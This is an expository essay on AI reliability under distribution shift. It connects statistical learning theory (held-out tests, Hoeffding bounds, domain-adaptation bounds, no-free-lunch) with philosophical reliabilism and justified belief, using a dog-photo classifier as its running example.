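# Reliability outside the training distribution, and the cases against which trust in an AI system's output is judged

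## Accuracy, distributions and reliable belief: the background

The reliability of an AI system is the share of its outputs that are correct over a stated set of cases, with each case weighted by how often it occurs. A model that is right 95% of the time on one set of cases may be right 60% of the time on another. Models often do worse on cases that do not come from the source of their training data, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) cases. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, ask a closely related question about what makes a way of forming beliefs reliable.

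Suppose a user submits an image file to a classifier and gets the output "this contains a dog". The user cannot see the image and knows only that the classifier scored 95% in testing. What that 95% measures partly determines whether the user can reasonably believe that the image contains a dog, and whether that belief could count as knowledge.

### Supervised learning and the held-out test

Classifiers of this kind are produced by supervised learning. Developers collect pairs of an input X (an image) and its correct label Y ("dog" or "no dog"), and a training procedure searches a large family of functions for one, f, that labels inputs with few mistakes. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, set up the problem in the standard way. They treat the pairs as random draws from a probability distribution P, which assigns probabilities to the possible cases, each an input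 with its correct label. The accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y when (X, Y) is drawn from P. Accuracy is therefore reliability over the cases in P, weighted by their probability. If P gives a high probability to sunlit photographs of Labradors, the accuracy of f will depend heavily on how well it labels those photographs.

Developers have to estimate accuracy, because measuring it directly would mean running f on everything P could produce. The score on the training data is a poor estimate. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a program that memorized every training image with its label would score perfectly on those images but would have to guess at any new one. Learning theorists have proved limits on how far the training score can differ from accuracy, which depend on the number of examples and the flexibility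 of the family of functions. For deep neural networks, the family is so flexible that the proofs would require perhaps trillions of examples to guarantee that the two are close, although such networks often do well in practice after training on thousands.

Developers therefore set some of the data aside before training and score the finished f on that part. Each held-out case is a fresh draw from P, and f was fixed before being tested on it, so the chance that f gets the case right equals f's accuracy. This makes the test score an unbiased estimate of accuracy, meaning that its average over all the test sets that could be drawn from P equals the accuracy. A particular test set can still be too easy or too hard. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is this split between training and test data.

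It stops working once the test scores influence the choice of f. If a developer tests twenty models, each with a true accuracy of 93%, on the same 1,000 cases, chance alone spreads their scores by roughly 0.8 percentage points either way. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will typically score about 94.5%. A developer who reports only that score overstates the model's accuracy by about 1.5 points, without any dishonesty. The overstatement can grow when the developer looks at a score, adjusts the model and tests again, because every round fits the model more closely to the peculiarities of those 1,000 cases. The textbook's name for this is adaptive overfitting. Grote and colleagues draw the strict conclusion that a test set is valid for only one use.

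Reusing a held-out set may do less harm in practice than this suggests. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. In each competition, entrants could score their models repeatedly against one held-out set, while the organisers used a separate set only once, to decide the final ranking. Comparing scores on the two sets, the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is somewhat reassuring about reuse, but Hardt also collects other complaints about benchmarks, including that models exploit artifacts in the data and that benchmark results do not transfer well to the real world.

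### How close the estimate is

An unbiased estimate can still be a long way off, and a developer needs to know how far. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a paper that first appeared in 1963, derived upper bounds on the probability that a sum of independent, bounded random quantities exceeds its mean by a given amount. Test answers fit this description if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in lecture notes for a course at Georgia Tech, apply the inequality to a single classifier. In terms of accuracy, for n test cases and any margin ε, their result is:

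Pr( |test score − accuracy| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Take n = 1,000 and ask for a margin that the estimate respects with 95% probability. The right-hand side must then equal 0.05, which gives 2,000ε² = ln 40 ≈ 3.69 and so ε ≈ 0.043. The test score will land within about 4.3 percentage points of the accuracy with a probability of at least 95%. For a classifier that got 950 of the 1,000 cases right, the corresponding interval runs from 90.7% to 99.3%. (The two 95% figures are unrelated. One is the classifier's score, the other the confidence in the margin.)

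The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many test cases, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400. The bound is conservative because it must hold for any accuracy. Scores vary most from one test set to the next when a classifier is right half the time, and much less when it is nearly always right. For a classifier with an accuracy near 95%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1.4 points on the same 1,000 cases.

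All of this applies to further cases drawn independently from the same P. Independence matters because a thousand frames from one video of one dog provide much less evidence than a thousand independent images. Drawing from the same P matters even more for the user, because the bound contains n and ε but no term for the difference between the test images and the user's image. If the test images came from family photo albums and the user's image came from a wildlife camera at night, a larger test set would give a more precise estimate of accuracy on album photographs but leave accuracy on night photographs as uncertain as before. Such a difference between the distribution of training or testing and the distribution of use is called distribution shift. Grote and colleagues note that it is present in many deployments, and that statistical learning theory provides no guarantees under it.

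The bound does not depend on the training distribution either. The function f can come from anywhere, as long as nobody changes it in response to the test. Training data matter because developers usually split one dataset into training and test sets, so the ordinary test score is in effect a score on the training distribution.

### Process reliabilism

An accuracy figure describes how a function performs on a distribution, and it takes a further theory to connect that to whether someone's belief is justified. The best-known such theory is process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a belief-forming process that mostly yields true beliefs. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) wanted to explain what makes beliefs justified without relying on other evaluative terms, such as "has good grounds". He observed that ways of forming beliefs that nearly everyone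 regards as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, produce errors much of the time, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. He proposed that this difference in reliability is the source of the difference in justification.

The theory also fits judgments about degrees of justification. In one of Goldman's examples, someone who believes they have just seen a mountain goat is better justified after a good look at 30 yards than after a glimpse from far away, and beliefs formed on distant glimpses are more often wrong. In another, which resembles advice on testing, a belief about a population is better justified when it rests on a random or varied sample than on a biased one.

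Goldman used "process" to mean an operation that takes inputs and produces beliefs, which makes it much the same sort of thing as f. He stressed that only a type of process can have a statistical property such as producing true beliefs 80% of the time. A single belief is just true or false, as a single classifier output is right or wrong. Any one act of believing belongs to many types at once, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the generality problem. Goldman left open how high the percentage must be for a belief to be justified, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold below 100% and presumably well above 50%.

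Applying this to the dog is complicated because Goldman, with some hesitation, restricted belief-forming processes to events inside the believer's nervous system, which excludes the classifier. The natural fix is to evaluate the user's practice of believing whatever the classifier outputs. That practice is an inference, and Goldman required that an inference start from justified beliefs and usually lead from true beliefs to true ones. The first condition is easy to meet because the user has read the output correctly, and the second is met to the extent that the classifier is right. Grote and colleagues describe a more recent view, computational reliabilism, that applies the idea directly to machines. On this view, a history of correct outputs helps justify trust in a model even if nobody can follow its inner workings.

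### Justification, knowledge and warrant

A justified belief can be false, because a process that is right 95% of the time also justifies the beliefs it produces in the other 5% of cases. Knowledge requires truth, and in 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier used short counterexamples to show that it requires more than justified true belief. For a similar counterexample using the classifier, suppose that the image shows a large toy husky in the foreground and a real dog half hidden behind a sofa. The classifier responds to the toy and outputs "dog". The user's belief is true, and it is justified if the classifier is reliable enough, but it is true by luck and few people would call it knowledge.

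This is a problem for the simplest reliabilist theory of knowledge. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* formulates it, a person knows something if and only if they believe it, it is true, and the belief comes from a reliable process. The belief about the half-hidden dog appears to meet all three conditions. Reliability may be enough, or nearly enough, for justification but not for knowledge.

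In the early 1990s, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga used the word "warrant" for whatever turns true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. Earlier writers had used the word, and Goldman had listed "warranted" beside "justified" as a term of appraisal, but Plantinga defined it by this role so that what warrant consists of could remain an open question. He denied that it consists of justification, at least if justification means having done one's intellectual duty, because a person with malfunctioning faculties can do that duty and still know very little. He thought reliability came closer but was still not enough, because a generally reliable faculty can go wrong in someone who is drunk or ill. His own account therefore requires faculties that are working properly, in an environment that suits them.

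### Facts the believer cannot check

Whether a process is reliable depends on the world, and a believer may be unable to find out. Goldman accepted this, and argued that a person who once had excellent evidence for a belief but has long since forgotten it may still be justified in holding it, even though they could not now defend it. The view that facts the believer cannot check may justify a belief is called externalism. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, contrasts it with an older internalist tradition, exemplified most clearly by Descartes, which looked for justification in what a thinker can discover by reflection alone. He points out that vision would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, so two people could be exactly alike from the inside while only one of them has justified beliefs.

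Two users of the classifier could differ in that way even if both read the same output and the same test report. The first has an image of the kind the developers tested, and the second has an image of a kind on which the classifier does no better than chance. A reliabilist who counts only images of the relevant kind will say that the first user is justified and the second is not, though neither user can tell which of the two they are.

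Many philosophers find this hard to accept. In 1980 Laurence BonJour gave the example of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence for or against his having it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour judged that Norman is not justified, however reliable the power. Goldman had already added a condition for people who ignore evidence against their own reliability, but Norman has no such evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a later reply, that people judge beliefs by mental lists of approved and disapproved processes, and clairvoyance sounds like something on the disapproved list. That may well explain why people judge Norman as they do, but it is less clear that it shows whether they are right.

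The user of the classifier is better placed than Norman because a test report is evidence. However, the report supports the belief about this image only if the tested images were relevantly like it, and the user cannot see the image. Evidentialism, which Beddor describes as a popular alternative to reliabilism, ties justification to the support of the believer's evidence. Evidentialists still have to say which test cases bear on the belief, just as reliabilists have to say in which cases the process must succeed.

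Goldman left that open. He defined reliability as a tendency to produce true beliefs, but declined to say whether this meant only the actual long-run frequency or also the frequency across realistic possible situations. He wrote that people ordinarily assume the frequency they have observed would roughly hold in both. Under distribution shift, that assumption fails. According to Beddor, perhaps the most common understanding today is that a reliable process yields a high ratio of true to false beliefs "in some relevant domain of situations". That domain still has to be specified, just as a statement of accuracy needs a P. For the user with the unseen image, it could be all the photographs in the world, the photographs that people actually submit to this classifier, or those from the same camera as this one. The classifier may score differently on each, so someone has to specify which cases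 count before the 95% can support a belief about the dog.

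## Can reliability be stated without naming a distribution?

Nobody would have to specify which cases count if a model had a reliability of its own, as a stone has a mass whichever scale it sits on. The argument that it has none goes like this:

1. Reliability is the proportion of a model's outputs that are correct.
2. When the possible cases are open-ended, there is no such proportion until each case, or each kind of case, has a weight.
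3. A learned model makes mistakes more often on some kinds of case than on others.
4. Different weightings therefore give the same model different reliabilities, and nothing in the model makes one weighting the right one.

Weights that add up to one are a probability distribution, so the conclusion is that reliability is always relative to some distribution.

Suppose the dog classifier is right about 98% of daylight photographs and 70% of night photographs. If nine in ten images are daylight ones, its reliability is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%, about the figure in the test report. If a user's images are half daylight and half night, its reliability is 84%, although the function f is the same. The mix can also change which of two models is more reliable. A model that is right about 90% of both kinds of photograph is less reliable than this classifier at a 90/10 mix and more reliable at 50/50.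 The two are equally reliable when about 71% of the images are daylight ones.

Publishing the two figures, 98% and 70%, is more useful than publishing 95.2%, because users can then apply their own mix. But these figures also depend on a distribution. The 70% is an average over night photographs, which include moonlit gardens, flash portraits and infrared footage, and it would change if their proportions did. Splitting the categories further doesn't remove this dependence, because the splitting ends at single images, each of which the classifier gets right or wrong. It is 100% reliable on a distribution of only the images it gets right, 0% reliable on one of only its mistakes, and anywhere in between on mixtures of the two. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) contains a similar observation about cases outside the training set: for essentially any error rate, one can construct a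 distribution on which a given classifier has that rate.

### Doing without weights

Someone who distrusts all weightings can report the worst case instead. The classifier's lowest accuracy on either kind of photograph is 70%, so its accuracy on any mix of the two will be at least that. This figure is sensible for a user who doesn't know what the mix will be, but it still requires a list of kinds. If the list also includes photographs taken through a fogged lens, and the classifier gets 40% of those right, the worst case falls to 40%. Dividing the list more finely can lower it further, and if every image counts as its own kind, the worst case is 0% for any classifier that makes one mistake. Such mistakes are easy to find using deliberately altered images or familiar objects in strange poses.

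Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that nobody can quantify the claim that the altered images "almost never" occur naturally, because there is no suitable characterisation of the space of possible natural images. This is a problem for excluding the images on that ground. It is also a problem for worst-case accuracy, which needs no probabilities over that space but does need its boundaries. On a definition reported by Grote and colleagues, a model is robust to changes in something, such as the deployment distribution, if its loss of accuracy stays acceptable across the range of changes one can reasonably expect. A claim that a model is robust is likewise incomplete unless it gives that range.

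Long addition is a better counterexample to the argument. Mathematicians can prove that the procedure gives the right sum for every pair of whole numbers, so it is 100% reliable under any weighting of the pairs. The premise about uneven error rates is false here, and we can state the procedure's reliability without naming a distribution. We still have to name a set of inputs, but "pairs of whole numbers" has sharp boundaries. The proof covers the procedure, not the people who use it. A pupil who sometimes forgets to carry will make more mistakes in twelve-digit sums than in two-digit ones, so the pupil's reliability depends on how often long sums come up.

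Nobody can give a proof of this kind for the dog classifier, even with more computing power. Proving a program correct requires a specification of the correct output for every input, and nobody can define "contains a dog" in terms of pixels. That is why developers train such a classifier on examples.

One more guarantee holds whatever cases turn up, but it is relative to how well competing methods perform. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, draw on a method that the philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed for combining m competing prediction methods. It predicts a weighted average of their predictions and gives exponentially more weight to methods with more past success. The guarantee is that after n rounds, its success rate trails that of the best competitor by at most 1.78 · √(ln m / n). With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, that is about 8.5 percentage points. But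 if the best of the ten was right only 60% of the time, the guaranteed success rate is only about 51.5%. The guarantee also requires someone to supply the correct answer after each round, and it covers only past rounds, not the next case. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that in unstable environments people can justify calling a method the best available but cannot justify calling it reliable without arguing in a circle. This circularity is Hume's problem of induction, which applies to every prediction from past to future, including those that nobody seriously doubts.

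### Weighting everything equally

Giving every possible input equal weight still means choosing a distribution, and for most purposes a bad one. There are only finitely many pixel grids of a given size, so one could compute the classifier's accuracy over all of them, counting each grid equally. Nearly all of these grids look like static on an untuned television. A program that always answered "no dog" would therefore score close to 100%, and that score would be useless to someone with a photograph. The result also depends on what one chooses to weight equally, because equal weights for pixel grids do not give equal weight to the scenes in front of a camera.

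A more interesting proposal gives equal weight to every possible labelling of the inputs and averages a prediction's accuracy over all of them, rather than measuring it against the correct labels alone. This leads to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl has three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell), so there are eight kinds of bowl, and the learner has to predict which kinds are tasty.

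Suppose the learner has tasted five kinds and three remain. Each of the three may be tasty or not, so eight labellings are still possible. A learner that predicts "tasty" for all three gets three right under one labelling, two right under three, one right under three, and none right under one. The average is (3 + 6 + 3 + 0) / 8 = 1.5 out of 3. Any other set of three guesses gives the same tally, with the scores falling on different labellings. A learner that extends the pattern in the five known bowls therefore averages 1.5, and so does one that predicts the opposite of the pattern. By the same counting, every method averages 50% on unseen cases, whatever the number of inputs. Wolpert scores only unseen cases because, as he explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), people usually don't want to measure the ability to reproduce a training set.

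Wolpert's own reading was that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Critics have replied that giving every labelling equal weight already assumes this. If all labellings are equally probable, the label of each new bowl of oatmeal is a fair coin toss however many bowls one has tasted, so nobody could learn anything about oatmeal by eating it. Wolpert answered that people who favour some algorithm must show that the true weights suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is his, since he has given no reason to think that the universe assigns chances to labellings, let alone equal ones. That seems right to me, but only about the equivalence claim. They still accept the weaker statement that for any method that maps data alone to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly while another such method does well.

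Every training method is biased towards some kinds of situation, and none can produce models that are reliable on every distribution.

### Families of environments

Research on causation offers a way to specify something broader than a single distribution. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed looking for variables whose relation to the outcome stays the same across several environments. The direct causes of an outcome should have this property as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. Invariant risk minimization, a method from 2019, applies the idea to a neural network by training it to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every training environment.

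Suppose a classifier is trained to detect dogs using two collections of photographs, each with dogs in half its images. The animal's outline indicates the correct label 85% of the time in both collections. The presence of a leash indicates it 95% of the time in one and 88% in the other. Ordinary training on the pooled images will favour the leash, which is the better cue in both. Training that looks for invariant cues will reject the leash, because its relation to the label varies, and keep the outline. On footage from a wildlife camera, where no animal wears a leash, the leash cue misses every dog and scores 50% if half the images contain one. The outline still scores 85%, provided its relation to the label holds there too.

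That proviso specifies a family of environments. Spelda and Stritecky point out that the method assumes a limit to how far distributions can shift, and two collections of photographs cannot establish that limit. Even with invariance, overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that in every environment a clear outline leads to the right label 98% of the time and a blurred one 70%. The relation between outline and label is then stable, but overall accuracy is 95.2% where nine in ten outlines are clear and 84% where half are.

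A classifier can fail in a new environment even when its features have the same distribution there as in the old one and it makes few errors in the old one. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, gives a simple counterexample to the related hope that these two conditions would be enough for features to transfer.

### Relative to which distribution?

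The argument supports the conclusion that a reliability figure is relative to some distribution, but not that this must be the training distribution. People often infer the second claim from the first, which is easy to do because textbook theory uses the same distribution for training a model and assessing it. When Grote and colleagues set out that theory, before they turn to deployment, they identify a model's reliability with its accuracy on samples from its training distribution.

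Neither the four steps nor Hoeffding's bound depends on training. If two teams train on different data but arrive at the same function f, their classifiers have the same accuracy on every distribution.

The test distribution is not necessarily the best one to train on. Training on one distribution and testing on another usually hurts performance, but *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) presents a theoretical exception for Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to yes or no. Some classes of these functions are learnable under a suitable training distribution but may not be learnable when the training and test distributions must match.

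The training distribution does provide evidence about reliability. A user who knows only that the developers trained on family albums has a reason to expect worse results on night footage, though a direct test on night footage would supersede that reason. The training distribution also helps to explain why f does well on images similar to those it was trained on, since the training procedure selected f for labelling the training images well.

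It is harder to say how far this explanation extends to other images. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. One function that fits these data outputs the correct animal whatever the pixel's color. Another outputs the correct animal when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. Both classify every training image correctly and are easy for a network to represent, but they disagree on every image whose top-left pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second function, but the training data do not rule it out.

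Aaronson and colleagues connect this to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. "Grue" means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Similarly, many functions can fit a network's training data, and which one it learns depends on what the learning procedure favours by default. The training distribution therefore cannot explain success outside itself without those defaults and some relation between the old cases and the new.

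### What a score on one distribution implies about another

The relation is easiest to see when the new distribution contains the same cases in different proportions. Aaronson and colleagues measure how many times more frequent an event can be in use than in training. If night photographs make up 10% of training cases and 50% of cases in use, and nothing else changes, no event is more than five times as frequent in use as in training. The classifier's error rate of 4.8% can therefore grow to 24% at most, and it actually grows to 16%. When deployment includes cases that never occurred in training, there is no such multiple, and Aaronson and colleagues think most of the cases people care about are of this kind.

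A well-known bound does not need the two distributions to share any cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the distribution with labelled data the source and the one of interest the target. For every classifier in a chosen class of functions, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Here d is the divergence between the two distributions. Any two functions in the class disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and ½d is the largest gap between those fractions for any pair. It lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single function in the class achieves.

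To prove the bound, let h* be the function with the lowest joint error. On the target, the classifier's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

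If the source error is 5%, ½d is 4% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 12%. If ½d is 95% instead, the bound is 103%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

In practice the second outcome is much more likely. One estimates d from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell source from target, which is easier with a more flexible class of functions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) shows a pair of datasets that a linear classifier cannot separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well, so the same data give drastically different divergences. In the red-pixel example, which is an extreme case, the two functions never disagree on red-pixel images and always disagree on yellow-pixel ones. If both belong to the class, ½d is 1 and the bound is vacuous, although hardly anyone would expect a real classifier to fail. Aaronson and colleagues write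 that the condition for a useful bound seems "virtually never to be satisfied" in the cases that matter in practice.

Estimating d from samples adds a further term. This term depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Even for a very simple class with a VC dimension of 10, and with 10,000 unlabelled images from each distribution, the term is more than 50 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to one percentage point would take tens of millions of images. The remaining term, λ, cannot be estimated without labels from the target, and someone with enough of those labels could measure the target error directly.

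### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A better algorithm might improve on this bound. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined what any algorithm could achieve with labelled images from the source and unlabelled images from the target. They considered three assumptions: that the divergence is small, that the best joint error is small, and that each input has the same correct label in both distributions. Researchers call the third assumption covariate shift, and it seems obviously true for pictures of dogs.

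It guarantees very little. Adding either a small divergence or a small joint error alone is not enough. In each case, for any algorithm and any sample size, some labelling of the target gives the algorithm at least an even chance of being wrong on at least half the target cases.

The example behind one of these theorems uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, form the source, and the even-numbered points form the target. The class contains only functions that equal 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Because the points alternate, every stretch of the line holds nearly the same share of source and target, so the divergence is tiny. The two distributions trivially share a labelling rule, since no point occurs in both. But the even-numbered points might all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and the learner's data are identical either way. Whatever the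 learner predicts, its error rates on these two possible targets add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% on at least one of them.

In the other theorem, the target is a small part of the source. If night photographs are 1% of an album, a function can mislabel all of them and lose only one percentage point of source accuracy, so a low joint error does little to determine how a learner should label them. Reweighting the source images to resemble the target does not solve this, because it can correct the learner's labels in one task and make them wrong in another that is indistinguishable from it in the training data.

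A small divergence and a small joint error are sufficient together, even without assuming that the labelling rule is constant. These worst-case results show that no algorithm has a guarantee without such assumptions, not that classifiers usually fail on new distributions. They also apply only to learners without labels from the target. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, later found that even under very strong assumptions, including that some function from a small class labels the target perfectly, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

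### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently looked for assumptions that are more realistic or easier to measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the theory is meant to make such assumptions explicit, not to promise extrapolation that works for every distribution.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, address the situation in which source and target contain different cases. Earlier bounds compare the correct labels for the same input in both distributions, which is impossible when no input occurs in both. Chen and Xia instead use optimal transport, which matches cases in one distribution with cases in the other so that the total dissimilarity between matched cases is as small as possible. This lets them define a change in labels between matched cases and derive a bound whose terms they can estimate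 from samples. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) develops the approach further and reports that the bound was tight in experiments on practical and synthetic tasks. If so, it improves on bounds that exceed 100%. The impossibility theorems still apply, though, because any estimator without the labels of the even-numbered points would give the same result whatever those labels were.

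Aaronson and colleagues require the two distributions to match only on the features that the learned function and the true labelling rule use. All other features can change arbitrarily. Their theorem assumes that the true rule depends on at most k of n features and that the learner considers only functions of at most k features. With enough examples, every such function that fits the training data will also do well on any distribution that matches in this way. In the red-pixel case, a learner that prefers functions of fewer features will ignore the pixel, so yellow pixels will do no harm.

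The number of examples needed grows in proportion to d + k log n, divided by the acceptable error, where d is now the VC dimension of the functions on any k features. Going from a thousand candidate features to a million only doubles the k log n term. Single pixels are poor features for recognizing a dog, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version in which the label depends on a few combinations of the inputs.

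The theorem explains why irrelevant changes are often harmless, which the older bound could not. To apply it, a user has to know which features the correct label depends on and whether their distribution has stayed the same. Both are obvious in the red pixel example. In a night photograph, darkness changes the outlines and textures people use to recognise a dog, so the distributions differ on the features that determine the label.

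## What makes a case out-of-distribution

A distribution over cases combines how often each input occurs, P(x), with how likely each label is to be correct for that input, P(y|x). Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by what changes.

In a covariate shift, such as the earlier change from 10% to 50% night photographs, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same.

In a label shift, the label frequencies, P(y), change, but the images that go with each label look the same. Suppose the classifier correctly classifies 95% of images with dogs and 95% of images without them, and that half the test images contained a dog. If only 1% of the images from a new camera contain a dog, its accuracy is still 95%. But out of 10,000 images, it will output "dog" for 95 of the 100 that contain a dog and 495 of the 9,900 that do not, so only 16% of its "dog" outputs will be correct.

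In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer or makes an answer more or less likely. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model trained on data from 2020 to predict COVID-19 from symptoms. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated, and a dry cough and loss of smell had become less common among infected people. Freiesleben and Grote present this as a label shift, but concept shift fits better because the relation between symptoms and disease changed. A developer can't detect such a change from inputs alone, however many there are.

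These categories can overlap. Adding dogless images to a set of dog photographs is a label shift, but it is also a covariate shift, because it changes P(x) without changing the correct answer for any image. A label shift in diagnosis is not a covariate shift if the same symptom can have different causes. A cough may come from COVID-19 or a cold, so when COVID-19 becomes more common, the probability that a cough indicates it rises.

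### Rare cases, impossible cases and missing labels

People also use "out-of-distribution" for single cases, and they mean at least three different things by it.

Sometimes people who call a case out-of-distribution mean that it is rare. Suppose one album photograph in 10,000 shows a dog in a Halloween costume. Such photographs belong to the album distribution, but a test set of 1,000 will contain none of them about 90% of the time. A classifier that got them all wrong would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The test score therefore provides almost no information about how well the classifier handles costumed dogs.

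A case may instead lie outside the distribution's support, which is roughly the set of inputs the distribution can produce. If nobody ever puts infrared photographs in family albums, no test set drawn from albums will include one, however large it is. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from rarity. If a million independently drawn training images include no infrared photographs, the true frequency could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. Taken strictly, the support may also be too large to be useful, since random sensor noise could in principle produce any grid of pixels. Researchers therefore often use density, loosely the amount of probability near an input. However, density depends on the scale used to measure the inputs. For example, measuring brightness logarithmically spreads dark images out, which makes their region look sparser.

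Finally, the correct answer may not be among the labels. If a classifier must choose between Labrador, husky and beagle, every possible output for a photograph of a cat is wrong. The classifier that only answers "dog" or "no dog" never has this problem. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term semantic shift for a change to labels that had zero probability in training. A classifier is certain to fail in such cases unless it can decline to answer, whereas it may well be right about a dog in a costume or a dog in an infrared image.

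### Far from what, and by what measure?

An image can only be out-of-distribution relative to a particular distribution, so anyone who calls it that has to specify which one. A night photograph that is ordinary for a wildlife camera would be strange in a family album.

Someone who calls an image out-of-distribution usually has to name a measure of distance, because they mean that the image is unlike the training images, and likeness depends on the measure. Absence from the training set is not enough, since every properly held-out test image is absent from it. Moving a photograph five pixels to the left changes most of its pixel values, although a person would hardly notice. An adversarial alteration changes the pixels by imperceptible amounts and may reverse the classifier's output. If distance is measured in pixel values, the harmless shift is the larger change. All methods that flag unfamiliar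 inputs rely on some choice of measure.

Comparing two collections of images is easier than comparing one image with a collection, but Freiesleben and Grote note that testing whether high-dimensional training and deployment data come from the same distribution still takes vast datasets and a lot of computing. Developers mostly justify assuming that the distributions match by using what they know about the domain, such as that both sets of images come from the same camera.

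### The convex hull

The convex hull of the training data seems to offer a way to separate in-distribution cases from out-of-distribution ones without choosing a threshold. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are not negative and add up to one. For points on a line, it is the interval from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Many people think of predictions inside the hull as interpolation and those outside it as extrapolation, and expect a model to be much better at interpolation.

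*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) adopts this definition and argues that interpolation almost never happens in data with more than about 100 dimensions. It cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

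This is because most of a high-dimensional object's volume lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, 99.4% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 5% of its radius, where new points easily fall outside the hull of the old ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that for data of high intrinsic dimension, generalization requires extrapolation even when training and test cases come from the same distribution.

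Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They kept a random subset of the features that a trained network computes from each image. For CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, 92% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images with 10 features, 21% with 20, and none with 30. These were ordinary test images, so by the usual standard they were in-distribution. An image can also lie inside the hull and still be out-of-distribution. Averaging two album photographs pixel by pixel produces a double exposure that is inside the hull by definition, though no album may contain anything like it. Being outside the hull is therefore a different property from being out-of-distribution.

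Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be drawn in a different space. He imagines two neurons that each respond most strongly to a different point on a line. A stimulus halfway between two training stimuli is inside their hull on the line. But plotting the two neurons' activity against each other turns the line into a curve, and the same stimulus then lies outside the straight segment between the training points.

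To find such a simpler space, he trained an autoencoder on the activity of 128 neurons in image classifiers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data to a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. This is decent evidence that the classifiers use few dimensions, but weaker evidence that they "really" interpolate, because compression can itself move points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner is in the hull of the others, but this was no longer visible after common methods reduced the corners to two dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that image classifiers needed significant, though limited, extrapolation even in a space of 64 features.

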